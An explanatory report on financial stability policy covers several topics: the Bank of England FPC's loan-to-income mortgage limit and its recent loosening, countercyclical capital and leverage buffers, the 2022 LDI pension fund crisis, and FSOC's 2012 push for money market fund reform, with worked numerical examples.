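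The FCA also found that between 2014 and 2025, mortgages of 3.5 to 4.5 times income went from the least common loan-to-income band below the limit to the most common. It sees this as a possible sign that lenders wanted to lend at higher multiples but could not. However, rising house prices would have pushed borrowers into that band even without a limit, so this is weak evidence by itself.

Nobody knows how many people the limit has kept from buying a home. The regulators hold data on completed mortgages, but they do not collect data on rejected applications that a lender might otherwise have approved, or on applications that people never made because a broker advised against it.

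### The buyer who could repay

One criticism of the limit is that a lender may refuse borrowers it expects to repay because it has already made as many high loan-to-income (LTI) loans as it can that quarter. Those borrowers may have secure jobs and pay more in rent than the mortgage would cost. The PRA accepts that the limit may affect younger people more. First-time buyers have taken 43% of high-LTI loans on average since 2014, and 54% in the second quarter of 2025. About half of all high-LTI loans have gone to London and the South East, where house prices are higher relative to income.

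Lenders have also argued for a looser limit. Nationwide, the largest building society, said this would help people who struggle to buy because of high rents, according to the BBC's *Mortgage lending rules change could help first-time buyers*. Building societies have the most to gain, because the law restricts them more than banks in the kinds of lending they can do.

The FPC's case for the limit holds even if these buyers never default. The household with the £225,000 loan repaid it in full, and the damage came from the spending it gave up. Borrowers and lenders have little reason to consider that damage when they agree a loan, just as none of the five banks in the earlier example had reason to consider how its sales affected the other four. Low mortgage losses, which Britain had in the years before 2014, therefore do not show that the limit is unnecessary.

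It is harder to judge how large the cost is and whether 15% of new mortgages at 4.5 times income or more is the right limit. In 2014 the FPC cited evidence that housing booms and busts had preceded more than two-thirds of systemic banking crises, and that recessions after property booms had been two to three times deeper than others. This is a good reason to worry about housing booms, but it doesn't show whether the limit should be 10%, 15% or 25%. The FPC has described its choice as balancing protection of the economy against leaving room for creditworthy people to borrow.

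The committee's other reply was that looser lending would remove barriers to home ownership only if it also increased the supply of housing, as Mortgage Solutions' *Some 3.9 million mortgage holders still to face impact of higher rates* (2025) reports. Otherwise, buyers with bigger loans mostly bid against one another for the same houses. The FCA's analysis of the 2026 changes also mentions the risk of higher prices in regions where homes are scarce. The committee's argument is a strong answer to anyone who expects looser limits to raise ownership across the country. It is little comfort to the nurse and the teacher, who compete with buyers who need smaller loans because their parents can help with the deposit.

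### The end of the affordability test

The FPC withdrew the affordability test in August 2022. It had concluded that the LTI limit did more than the test to restrain total household debt when house prices rise faster than incomes, and that the limit and the FCA's ordinary affordability rules would give enough protection.

The household above shows why the affordability test was weaker than the LTI limit in a boom. If the household takes the mortgage over 35 years instead of 25, its monthly payment at 7% falls from £1,590 to £1,437, and it may pass where it would have failed. If reversion rates drop by a point, the test rate drops with them. Longer terms and lower reversion rates both tend to occur when credit is easy, and both let the household borrow more on the same income. The LTI limit does not loosen, because the loan is still 4.5 times income.

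Lenders still had to check affordability under the FCA's rules, and these checks continued to affect the number of large loans. During the rise in living costs that followed, the high-LTI share fell slightly because borrowers found the checks harder to pass. After the FCA issued a statement on its mortgage rules in March 2025, lenders lowered the interest rates they used in the checks. Mortgage Solutions reports that the reduction was around one percentage point at the median between the first and third quarters. The high-LTI share rose from 7.6% in the second quarter to 9.5% in the third, but it had been about that high in the first quarter, and the FPC said it was too soon to judge the effect.

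### One limit for the whole market

In July 2025 the FPC considered why lenders were using so little of their 15% allowance. Some did not want to make many large loans, and the limit did not let them transfer their unused allowance to lenders that did. Most of the others were staying below the limit to avoid breaching it. The committee revoked its 2014 recommendation and issued a new one, which allows individual lenders to exceed 15% as long as the market as a whole remains consistent with that limit.

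The FPC described this as the original intention. It may have been, but the 2014 recommendation asked the regulators to ensure that lenders did not make more than 15% of "their total new residential mortgages" at high LTI, which reads more naturally as a limit on each lender.

The regulators loosened the limit at once. The PRA offered banks and building societies a waiver from its 15% rule, according to its *PRA review of the LTI flow limit rule*, and the FCA invited its lenders to apply for individual guidance to the same effect. Firms that took the waiver had to report any big change to their business plans and update the PRA monthly on their high-LTI lending, according to The Intermediary's *PRA adjusts LTI flow limit to boost FTB lending*. Most applicants were building societies. The regulators published a joint proposal for permanent rules in April 2026.

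Suppose one lender makes 85,000 of the year's 850,000 mortgages and is at the old limit, with 12,750 high-LTI loans. If it doubles its share to 30%, or 25,500 loans, and other lenders carry on as before, the market total rises from 76,000 to 88,750. That is 10.4% of all new mortgages, well within the market-wide limit.

It gets more complicated when several lenders do this together. Let the constrained lenders, with 18% of the market, all start at 15% and move to 40%. The market still has room. Then suppose that the other lenders, who have been cautious so far, grow bolder and move up to 12%:

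| | Constrained lenders (153,000 loans) | Other lenders (697,000 loans) | Whole market (850,000 loans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22,950 (15%) | 53,050 (7.6%) | 76,000 (8.9%) |
| Constrained lenders move to 40% | 61,200 (40%) | 53,050 (7.6%) | 114,250 (13.4%) |
| Other lenders move to 12% | 61,200 (40%) | 83,640 (12%) | 144,840 (17.0%) |

The market in the example is now over the limit. Under the April 2026 proposal, the regulators could require every lender above 15% to cut its excess by a fixed fraction each quarter, by publishing a notice. They gave one fifth as an example. A lender at 40% is 25 points over, so it would come down by 5 points to 35%, then to 31%, then to 27.8%. After those three steps the market is back at 14.8%. The lenders at 12%, whose growth took the total over the limit, would only have to stay below 15%.

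The first group will have known the terms, though this may still seem unfair to them. The PRA would publish the market share every quarter, and the board of any lender that chose to go above 15% would have to be able to show that the lender could bring the figure down again. Lenders would not have to withdraw mortgage offers they had already made. Under the alternative, a cap on every lender, the market stayed at about 9% for a decade.

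The new design limits the market less firmly than the old one. When every lender of significant size had its own 15% cap, the market could not go far above 15%, whatever the PRA thought about the state of housing. Now the regulators must first judge that the share across the market is "inconsistent" with 15%, and they may let a breach pass if they expect it to last only one quarter. They would have to make that judgement during a housing boom, with first-time buyers and building societies watching, when inaction bias is likely to be strongest. Because months pass between a mortgage offer and the completed loan, the regulators also do not expect their data to reflect a reduction accurately until three more quarters have passed.

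In the analysis published with the proposal, the PRA estimated costs and benefits for lenders and borrowers but did not reassess the risk to the wider economy, on the grounds that the FPC had already considered it. The independent panel that reviews the PRA's cost-benefit work asked whether the change would increase lending, since unconstrained lenders might already have been serving the customers whom constrained lenders turned away. The answer would depend on the borrower's income, judging by Peydró and colleagues' findings.

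The consultation closed on 1 July 2026, and the regulators issued final rules in the following months. The FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* confirms that individual lenders may exceed 15%, that the regulators will calculate the market share each quarter, and that the PRA will publish it. If the FCA needs its lenders to cut back, it can issue temporary extra guidance and check that they follow it.

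In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2026), dated 28 October, the Chancellor, John Healey, welcomed the 2025 decision and asked the FPC to consider how the LTI framework could better support home ownership "without prejudicing financial stability". In 2014 Osborne had told the committee not to hesitate to use its new powers to restrict lending. The committee can refuse Healey's request. Its account of household finances has become less reassuring since June 2026, when it judged that household debt was low by historical standards. A month after Healey's letter, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that higher interest rates and costs were eroding the financial headroom of some households.

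## UK bank capital: a committee that sets the tool itself

The FPC limited mortgage lending by asking two regulators to act, but it can change banks' capital requirements itself. Each quarter it sets the UK rate of the countercyclical capital buffer. The PRA's rules refer to whatever rate the FPC has chosen, so they don't have to be rewritten when it changes. Banks get 12 months' notice of an increase, or less in exceptional circumstances. A cut can take effect the same day, and the FPC must then say how long it expects to go without raising the rate.

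According to the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer*, the committee's main aim is to help banks absorb shocks without an unwarranted cut in lending.

### What one percentage point costs

Regulators weight a bank's loans and other exposures by risk. The average weight at major UK banks was about 30% in 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026). At that weight, a bank with £1 trillion of exposures, all in the UK, has £300 billion of risk-weighted assets, so raising the buffer by one percentage point means £3 billion more capital. The UK rate applies only to UK lending, so if half the bank's lending were in countries with a zero rate, it would need only £1.5 billion more.

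Suppose the bank's total requirement is 13%, it has exactly the £39 billion of capital it needs, and the FPC cuts the buffer by a percentage point. The bank can use the freed £3 billion to absorb losses, as in the five-bank example, or to lend more. At the new requirement of 12%, £39 billion can support £325 billion of risk-weighted assets. The extra £25 billion allows about £83 billion of new loans at the average risk weight. A small release of capital can therefore produce a very large headline figure for lending, but that figure assumes the bank uses all its spare capital to lend, which it need not do.

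Banks may use a buffer even if the FPC hasn't released it, but then automatic limits apply to dividends, bonuses and interest on some of their bonds. Banks try to avoid these limits, including by lending less. A release lowers the level of capital at which the limits start.

### Six increases and two cuts

The FPC kept the rate at zero until 2016. It has changed the rate eight times since:

| Decision | New rate | Took effect | Main reason |
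|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5% | Never (due March 2017) | Risks had returned to a normal level after the crisis |
| July 2016 | 0% | At once | The Brexit vote might lead banks to restrict lending |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | June 2018 | Normal risks; a gradual rise because bank profits were weak |
| November 2017 | 1% | November 2018 | Second step of the same rise |
| December 2019 | 2% | Never (due December 2020) | A higher rate for normal times |
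| March 2020 | 0% | At once | The Covid-19 pandemic |
| December 2021 | 1% | December 2022 | Economic recovery; first step back to 2% |
| July 2022 | 2% | July 2023 | Return to normal; banks had capital to spare |

Two of the six increases never took effect. The FPC cancelled the first after 14 weeks, 12 days after the referendum. When the committee raised the rate in 2017, it promised to cut it again if a shock threatened lending, as FXStreet's *BOE FSR* (2017) reports. The committee did so in March 2020.

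Raising the rate again took much longer. In June 2020 the FPC expected to keep it at zero until at least March 2021, and said the pace of any increase would depend on how much capital banks had lost (LexBlog, 2020). The 2% rate took effect 40 months after the cut. Some of this delay was deliberate, because a bank that expects to rebuild its capital within a year has little reason to use it now.

The release seems to have helped. The Bank cites work by Mathur and colleagues (2023), who found that the banks whose requirements fell most during the pandemic tightened their lending conditions less than other banks and were less likely to take defensive steps. The study compares banks with one another, so it is weaker evidence of how much lending the release added overall, and the government was also guaranteeing many business loans at the time.

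The December 2019 decision was cancelled, but it still mattered because the FPC had concluded that the buffer rate should be 2%, not 1%, when risks were normal. According to UK Finance's *With greater additional CCyB resilience comes lower Pillar 2A add-ons*, an external FPC member had argued that the buffer would have needed to be 3.5% to 5% before the 2008 crisis, and that it would be hard to reach that level from 1%. To offset the higher buffer, the PRA planned to reduce Pillar 2A, a minimum requirement it sets for each bank to cover risks that the standard rules miss. The aim was to replace capital that banks must always hold with capital that the FPC can release.

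### An order on leverage

The FPC has ordered a leverage limit, though never a mortgage limit. It asked for the power in October 2014, Parliament approved it the following spring, and in July 2015 the committee directed the PRA to apply a leverage ratio to the largest banks and building societies. The PRA's rules took effect in January 2016, six months after the direction. The mortgage limit, which the FPC recommended, became binding in about four months. A leverage ratio is more complicated to write into rules, but these two cases are no evidence that orders take effect faster than recommendations.

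The FPC set a minimum leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold capital worth at least 3% of their total exposures, with no risk weights. It added two buffers, one for systemically important banks and one that moves with the countercyclical buffer. Each is 35% of the matching risk-weighted buffer. In 2016 the committee excluded banks' reserves at central banks from the calculation, and it later raised the minimum to 3.25% to make up for this.

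The 35% figure worked less well as banks moved into assets with lower risk weights. In 2016, when the average weight was about 38%, one point on the countercyclical buffer added £3.8 billion to the risk-weighted requirement of a bank with £1 trillion of exposures and £3.5 billion to its leverage requirement. At today's average of 30%, it adds £3 billion to the risk-weighted requirement and still adds £3.5 billion to the leverage requirement. The PRA had also partly offset the move to a 2% buffer by cutting Pillar 2A, but nobody made a matching cut to the leverage minimum. The FPC now calls the result an unintended consequence, which affected lenders focused on the UK most. Yet in its 2024 annual review of the direction, the FPC had confirmed that the framework "remained appropriate" (Bank of England, 2024).

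In July 2026 the FPC and PRA said they intended to consult on a redesign. For the example bank, with a systemic buffer of 2% of risk-weighted assets, the change would look like this:

| Part of the leverage requirement | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | £32.5bn (3.25%) | £30bn (3%) |
| New general buffer | None | £2.5bn (0.25%) |
| Systemic buffer | £7bn (0.7%) | £10bn (1%) |
| Countercyclical buffer | £7bn (0.7%) | None |
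| Total | £46.5bn | £42.5bn |

The total falls by £4 billion, or 0.4% of exposures. The FPC expected a fall of about 0.2% for large banks together. The part the authorities could release in a crisis rises from £7 billion to £12.5 billion, because the PRA also plans to release the systemic buffers of domestic banks. According to Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero* (2026), the PRA might cut these buffers to zero and then rebuild them over several years, with 12 months' notice of each stage.

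FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements* reports concerns among some FPC members that the changes could increase risks in financial markets. A looser leverage ratio most helps banks with a lot of assets that carry low risk weights, such as short-term loans to hedge funds secured by government bonds. The FPC therefore postponed part of its assessment until the autumn to look at the effect on those markets.

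### From 14% to 13%

The leverage redesign was part of a wider review of how much capital banks need. In 2015 the FPC set a system-wide benchmark for Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses first, of about 14% of risk-weighted assets. It reaffirmed this in 2019 and lowered it to about 13% in December 2025. The benchmark does not bind individual banks, but it strongly influences the requirements that the PRA sets, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

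The committee arrives at the number by weighing two effects on long-run growth. More capital makes borrowing somewhat more expensive, but it also makes crises rarer and less costly. The FPC said a lower figure was justified because some banks had become less important to the system, regulators had become better at measuring risk, and there was now a working procedure for closing a failed bank.

The FPC completed the review in November 2026. The average Tier 1 requirement for large banks focused on the UK would fall from 13.6% to 13%, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). That would cut the example bank's requirement by £1.8 billion. Together with the leverage changes, it would lower the binding requirement for major banks by about half a percentage point in normal times. The FPC sets the buffer rate, but the PRA sets most of the other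 requirements and still has to consult on the details. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that further consultations will follow in the first half of 2027.

### Does owning the tool cure inaction bias?

The United States has the same buffer. The Federal Reserve sets it for the largest banking groups, and FSOC can only recommend a change. In March 2019, almost ten years into an economic expansion, the Federal Reserve's Board voted four to one to leave the rate at zero, with Lael Brainard dissenting. When the pandemic began a year later, there was no buffer to release. The Board has not raised the rate since.

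Controlling the buffer isn't enough, since the Federal Reserve controlled it too. The more important difference is probably the starting point. The Federal Reserve's policy is to raise the buffer when risks are meaningfully above normal, so officials have to make the case for tightening in the middle of a boom. The FPC decided in a quiet period that the normal rate was 2%, so the buffer stays in place if the committee does nothing.

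This also means the British record is a weaker test of inaction bias than six increases suggest. Each increase moved the rate towards the FPC's idea of normal, and the rate has never gone above that level. In 2026 the FPC judged that the chance of several linked shocks had risen but still left the rate at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). Its defence, made in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025), is that the buffer covers losses on UK lending, and that UK households and companies have fairly low debts. That is reasonable, but a committee reluctant to tighten could have given the same answer.

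### The pressure to loosen

The FPC can raise or lower capital requirements on its own, and since 2025 its changes have mostly been cuts. The government has encouraged this. In HM Treasury's remit letter of 28 October 2026, the Chancellor asked for the reforms "as quickly as possible" and said he expected further proposals, in particular on overlapping requirements for domestic lending. Four weeks later, the FPC proposed a cut of this kind. It had already promised to report on those overlaps by the end of the year, so the letter may have made no difference, but outsiders can't easily tell.

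Critics of the lower benchmark made two main objections in the responses that the Bank published in July. They said that 13% is towards the bottom of the range that academic studies recommend, at a time when economic and political risks are growing. They also said that the FPC relies too much on the procedure for closing failed banks, because some authorities abroad had intervened in recent banking troubles without using it. Some also doubted that banks would lend more, and expected the freed-up capital to go to shareholders.

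The Bank estimates that the reforms could support £175 billion of extra lending, a figure best read as a ceiling. The FPC had concluded in July that capital was not a material constraint on lending, and it expected any benefit to come mainly through slightly cheaper borrowing. Major banks also paid £9.2 billion to shareholders in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The FPC argues that a resilient banking system is the most important contribution it can make to growth, so it does not have to trade one for the other. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports the committee's warning in November that reducing capital requirements "much further would risk financial instability". Several industry respondents wanted a lower normal rate for the countercyclical buffer, pointing to lower rates abroad, but the FPC kept it at 2% and cut the fixed requirements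 instead. This leaves the committee with as much to release in the next crisis as before.

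## The 2022 UK pension fund crisis: a risk outside the committee's powers

The FPC sets a buffer for banks but has no comparable tool for pension funds. In 2018 it examined the risk that borrowing could force pension funds and others to sell assets quickly. This happened in the UK government bond market in September 2022, and the Bank of England had to step in as a buyer. The crisis raises the question of how useful it is for a committee to identify a risk early in a sector over which it has no authority.

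### Borrowing to match a promise

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members an income for life, based on their salaries. The cost of this promise depends on interest rates. Paying someone £1 million in 30 years takes £552,000 today if the money earns 2% a year, and £412,000 if it earns 3%. When rates fall, the promise costs more, but long-term gilts (UK government bonds) also gain value, so a scheme that holds enough of them is protected.

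Many of these pension schemes could not afford enough gilts. More than 40% of the schemes were in deficit in 2021, according to a letter to a parliamentary committee from the Bank of England's then deputy governor for financial stability (Cunliffe, 2022). A scheme in deficit also wants shares and other investments that might close the gap. Liability-driven investment (LDI) lets a scheme hold both by buying gilts partly with borrowed money or getting the same exposure through derivatives. By 2022 schemes had over £1 trillion in such strategies.

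Take a scheme with £80 million of assets and promises worth £100 million. It keeps £60 million in shares and puts £20 million into an LDI fund. The fund borrows another £40 million from a bank and buys £60 million of gilts, which the bank holds as security. Now gilt yields, the return a buyer gets at the current price, rise by one percentage point, and suppose that this cuts the price of long gilts by 20%. The fund wants to keep its gilts at three times its own money, so it has to sell half of what it has left. Other funds are doing the same, and their sales push the price down by another 10%:

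| Step | Gilts | Debt | Fund's own money | Gilts as a multiple of own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £60.0m | £40.0m | £20.0m | 3.0 |
| Gilts lose 20% | £48.0m | £40.0m | £8.0m | 6.0 |
| Fund sells £24m, repays debt | £24.0m | £16.0m | £8.0m | 3.0 |
| Price falls another 10% | £21.6m | £16.0m | £5.6m | 3.9 |
| Fund sells another £4.8m | £16.8m | £11.2m | £5.6m | 3.0 |

A fund that didn't sell after the first fall would have £3.2 million of its own money left after the second, and a third fall of 10% would leave it owing more than its assets were worth. The bank would then take the gilts and probably sell them all. As with the five banks, each fund does better by selling early, but their combined selling drives the price down.

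The pension scheme, meanwhile, is better off. If the value of its promises has also fallen by 20%, to £80 million, the £68 million it has left after the first fall leaves a deficit of £12 million, down from £20 million. It could rescue the fund by selling £8 million of shares and sending over the cash. But that takes longer than selling gilts, which the fund can do in a day if there are buyers. The delay is greater in a pooled fund, where the manager has to collect money from many small schemes whose trustees may need advice before they agree.

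### The assessment of 2018

In 2017 the FPC asked for a study of borrowing outside the banks, and it published the results in the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of November 2018. The Bank's staff calculated how much cash 103 large insurers, pension funds and investment funds, with about £1.8 trillion of assets, would have to hand over on their interest-rate derivatives if rates suddenly rose. If rates rose by one percentage point, some would run short, by £1.4 billion in total. That was 9% of the cash they would owe, and small compared with normal trading in corporate bonds, which the staff assumed they would sell. The FPC concluded that the risk of forced sales was "currently limited" but that the authorities needed to monitor it better. The Governor and the Chancellor repeated that the risk was currently limited when they met that December, according to the official *Record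 of the meeting between the Governor of the Bank of England* (2018).

The test looked severe at the time, because ten-year sterling swap rates had not risen by a full point in a single week since at least 1990. But it covered cash calls on derivatives and not on loans secured by gilts, which the same report identified as the most common way of doing LDI. The pension funds it covered were the biggest users of derivatives, whereas the pooled funds that served smaller schemes had the most trouble in 2022. It also took the rise in rates as given and did not estimate how far the funds' own gilt sales would push rates up. This was the microprudential view of risk that Borio had described in 2003. The FPC did say that its analysis was partial, and it listed calls on secured loans among the omissions.

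After that, the Bank mostly monitored the risk. It helped the Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace schemes, to survey their borrowing in 2019, and later passed on lessons from the market turmoil of March 2020. In a second letter, Cunliffe (2022) disclosed that the retailer Next had told the Bank's agents in 2017 that higher rates might force LDI funds to sell assets, though Next thought the risk fairly low. Neither of his letters mentions any formal FPC recommendation on LDI before the crisis. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that Cunliffe told MPs the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds.

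Responsibility was scattered, and the FPC had less influence over some parts of the chain than others:

| Part of the chain | Who regulated it | What the FPC could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pension schemes and their trustees | The Pensions Regulator | Recommend, with no duty to reply |
| Managers of LDI funds | FCA | Recommend on a comply-or-explain basis |
| The funds themselves, many of them in Ireland | Authorities abroad | Recommend, with no duty to reply |
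| Banks that lent to the funds | PRA | Recommend on a comply-or-explain basis |
| Consultants who advised trustees | Nobody | Ask the Treasury to have them regulated |

The committee could still have recommended that the PRA require banks to demand a bigger cushion from the funds they lent to, though this would not have covered lenders the PRA did not supervise.

The old "underlap" between regulators had also returned. Stephen Pugh, an adviser to trustees, once asked the Pensions Regulator about a possible source of instability in the inflation-linked market. In a reply quoted in a Commons committee's June 2023 report, the regulator said its guidance assumed the Bank of England would succeed in keeping the financial system stable. The Bank, meanwhile, was relying on the Pensions Regulator to watch the schemes.

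### Thirteen days of buying

On Friday 23 September 2022 the government announced large unfunded tax cuts. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by 0.3 percentage points that day and 0.5 on the Monday. LDI managers warned the Bank that if this went on they would have to sell at least £50 billion of long gilts, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. Yields eased on Tuesday morning, then jumped by 0.67 points. Before that week, the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points. On Tuesday evening several managers said that some of their funds were about to owe more than they owned and would probably start winding up the next day.

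On Wednesday 28 September, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long gilts every weekday until 14 October. The FPC had recommended that the Bank act, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. Long gilt yields fell by more than one percentage point that day.

The Bank had hardly bought anything by then, and the government had not changed its plans. This is good evidence that fear of forced sales explained much of the rise in yields, although the Bank postponed its planned gilt sales that morning, which must have helped bring yields down. Not everyone accepted that collapse was near. The Pensions Regulator said most schemes had sensible plans for meeting calls for cash. That may be true, but those plans would not have helped the funds that were about to fail.

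The Bank bought £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion of gilts offered in the first six auctions, because it would not pay above its reserve price. LDI managers then reported that much of their selling would come in the final week, once they knew how much cash their pension schemes could send. On 10 October the Bank doubled the daily limit to £10 billion. The next day it bought inflation-linked gilts for the first time, after their yields rose by 0.63 percentage points in a day. The Bank had been ready to buy up to £90 billion of gilts, but when the purchases ended on 14 October, as planned, it had bought £19.3 billion, mostly from LDI managers. By then the LDI funds had raised tens of billions of pounds from their investors.

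### The 2.5-point minimum

In November 2022 the Pensions Regulator issued guidance that LDI funds should be able to withstand a three-percentage-point rise in yields. Most already could, as the average buffer had reached three to four points, according to Professional Pensions' *BoE recommends further regulatory action on LDI*. In December the FPC recommended that regulators keep the funds resilient while it worked out a lasting minimum.

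The committee recommended that the Pensions Regulator specify minimum levels of resilience in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2023), published on 29 March 2023. It judged that funds should be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Of this, 1.7 points was to prevent forced selling, according to Central Banking's *BoE proposes minimum resilience for LDI funds*. That is just above the 1.6-point rise in yields over a few days in 2022. Breeden said in *The building blocks of resilience*, a speech she gave as a senior Bank official, that funds should hold more resilience than the minimum, depending on their own risks.

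The fund in the example would fail this test. Its £20 million covers a one-third fall in the price of its gilts, which corresponds to a rise in yields of about 1.7 percentage points. To survive a rise of 2.5 points it needs £30 million, so the scheme has to move another £10 million out of shares. The pensions minister, Laura Trott, told MPs that larger buffers cost employers money and reduce investment elsewhere, but that the change was right (Work and Pensions Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

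The Pensions Regulator published its guidance within a month, according to its letter to the FPC on progress with the committee's recommendations (The Pensions Regulator, 2024). This was faster than the four months taken to introduce the mortgage limit, even though the regulator had no legal duty to respond. But it issued only guidance, and did so after the crisis had settled whether action was needed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Government responses to WPC inquiry on use of LDI in DB schemes* reports the government's admission that the regulator cannot directly restrict LDI, because trustees and employers decide investment strategy.

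The binding rules came from Ireland and Luxembourg, where most of the pooled funds are based. In April 2024 the authorities there required sterling LDI funds to hold a buffer large enough to withstand a rise of three percentage points in gilt yields, almost five and a half years after the FPC's 2018 assessment and 19 months after the crisis.

### Should the FPC's reach include pensions?

In February 2023, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee asked the government to let the FPC direct pensions regulators that failed to deal with a risk, and to give the Pensions Regulator a duty to consider the wider financial system. UK Parliament's *Leveraged LDI strategies worsened September 2022 financial turmoil says Lords Committee* (2023) also lists proposals for much stricter limits on borrowing and for regulating investment consultants.

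Two weeks later Baroness Bowles, a member of that committee, proposed a milder change, in an amendment to a bill then before the Lords. It would have added the Pensions Regulator to the comply-or-explain clause, alongside the PRA and FCA, for recommendations on pension funds' investment strategies (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate*, 2023). It would also have let the FPC ask the three regulators for a joint annual report on those strategies.

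The minister, Baroness Penn, replied that the FPC's powers were sufficient, since it could already make recommendations to the Pensions Regulator or anyone else. Lord Vaux asked what had gone wrong, given that the crisis had happened anyway. Penn answered that the reviews so far had not found a lack of powers. Bowles largely agreed, but complained that the FPC had spotted the problem and done very little. She wanted pensions written into the Act to prevent a repeat.

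If the committee already had enough power and didn't use it, giving it more is an odd remedy. A power of direction would probably have changed little in 2018, when the FPC regarded a one-percentage-point rise in yields as a severe test. If it had ordered every fund to hold a buffer against a rise of that size, which Trott said regulators had considered reasonable, the buffer would have run out on the third trading day of the crisis.

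The duty to explain might have done more. According to Bowles, the 2019 work left out smaller schemes because the Pensions Regulator said it could not put the burden on them, and the Bank and the FPC accepted this. Others could have challenged a written explanation, perhaps by pointing out that small schemes were likely to be the slowest to find cash.

Parliament did not adopt the amendment. In its June 2023 report, the Commons Work and Pensions Committee called the regulatory framework "complex and fragmentary" and said that more should have been done about the risks identified in 2018. It broadly supported another FPC recommendation, made in March 2023, to give the Pensions Regulator a remit to take financial stability into account.

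In November 2023 the government said it accepted that recommendation. But Pensions Age's *Govt responds to WPC LDI inquiry* reports that it did not extend the regulator's remit. Instead, the regulator would collect more data and agree working arrangements with the Bank. In January 2024 the regulator told the FPC that the decision on a formal objective still lay with the Department for Work and Pensions.

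## FSOC and money market funds: pressing another regulator to act

Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, FSOC can make recommendations that American financial regulators must answer in writing. Baroness Bowles wanted a similar requirement for the Pensions Regulator to answer the FPC's recommendations after the pension fund crisis. FSOC first used its power in November 2012, to press the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for tighter rules on money market funds.

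### Leaving at a dollar

A money market fund pools cash from savers, companies and public bodies, lends it out for short periods, and lets investors withdraw on any day. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and companies, and usually pay more interest than funds that hold government debt. Ordinary mutual funds buy back their shares at that day's value of their assets, but the SEC let money market funds round the price to $1 as long as the assets were worth within half a cent of that per share. A fund that falls further and has to reprice its shares "breaks the buck".

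The SEC's June 2013 proposal, *Money Market Fund Reform; Amendments to Form PF*, gives an example of how rounding encourages a run. A fund with a million shares and $1 million of assets loses $4,000, so each share is worth 99.6 cents, which still rounds to $1. A quarter of the investors leave and collect $250,000. The other 750,000 shares have $746,000 behind them, or 99.47 cents each, so the fund can break the buck without any further loss on its investments. The investors who stayed bear the whole $4,000 loss.

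A company with $10 million in a larger fund with the same percentage loss would be down about $53,000 if it stayed while a quarter of the other investors left. If it left for a week, it would give up about $1,900 of interest, at a yield of 1% a year. It therefore has reason to leave if it thinks other investors might leave first, even if it doesn't expect the fund's investments to get worse.

Investors seldom noticed such losses before 2008 because the companies that managed the funds usually covered them, though they had no duty to. On 16 September 2008 the managers of the Reserve Primary Fund did not cover its losses. The fund had $62 billion of assets, including 1.2% in debt of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had just failed. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012), the fund's investors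 tried to withdraw about $40 billion in two days. Within days, investors had taken more than $300 billion out of prime funds, and even the most creditworthy companies could not borrow in the commercial paper market, where they raise short-term money. The Treasury guaranteed more than $3 trillion of fund shares to help stop the run.

### Three commissioners out of five

In 2010 the SEC made money market funds hold more cash and shorter-term debt, and called this a first step. In its 2011 and 2012 annual reports, FSOC unanimously urged the SEC to go further. By the summer of 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, had a plan to make funds either give up their fixed $1 share price or both hold capital against losses and delay part of each withdrawal, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fight to Reform Money Market Funds Continues* (2012).

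The vote due on 29 August would only have opened the plan to public comment, but Schapiro needed the votes of three of the five commissioners. On 22 August, Schapiro (2012) announced in *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform* that three of them would not support it. They were Luis Aguilar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Troy Paredes and Daniel Gallagher.

Aguilar objected that the plan covered only one part of the cash management industry, much of which regulators hardly oversaw, and that tighter rules for money market funds could push cash into the rest. He preferred a broader consultation first, according to *Commissioner Aguilar Responds to Chairman's Statement on Money Market Fund Reform* (Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation, 2012). Paredes and Gallagher thought Schapiro had not made her case. In mid-September the three asked the SEC's economists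 to study why investors had fled in 2008, how well the 2010 rules worked, and what further reform might do.

### Three options and a threat

On 27 September the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, wrote to the other members of FSOC urging the council to act because the SEC had not. The council voted unanimously on 13 November to propose recommendations to the SEC, according to JD Supra's *Money Market Funds FSOC Proposes Reform* (2012). Schapiro had a vote on FSOC, so she was in effect asking her own commission to reconsider.

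FSOC offered three options, which the SEC could combine:

- **A floating price.** Funds would buy back shares at their market value, like other mutual funds.
- **A small buffer with a hold-back.** Funds would keep up to 1% of their assets to absorb losses. An investor who left would wait 30 days for 3% of its recent balance above $100,000.
- **A 3% buffer.** FSOC might settle for a smaller buffer if it saw adequate evidence that stricter diversification rules also made funds safer.

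The hold-back is the cleverest of these. The company with $10 million would have to leave $297,000 behind for a month. Losses beyond the fund's buffer would fall first on the money held back from investors who had recently left, and only then on those who stayed. If the Reserve Primary Fund's Lehman debt had been worth nothing, a 1% buffer would have absorbed most of the 1.2% loss. The remaining $124 million would have come out of roughly $1.2 billion held back from the investors who had asked for $40 billion, so they would have borne it instead of the investors who stayed.

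The 3% buffer was simpler but expensive. In September and October 2008, 29 funds reported losses so big that they would have broken the buck without their managers' help. The buffer would have covered the average loss at these funds, which was 2.2%, but it would have required up to $51 billion of capital from managers or investors to cover $1.7 trillion of prime funds.

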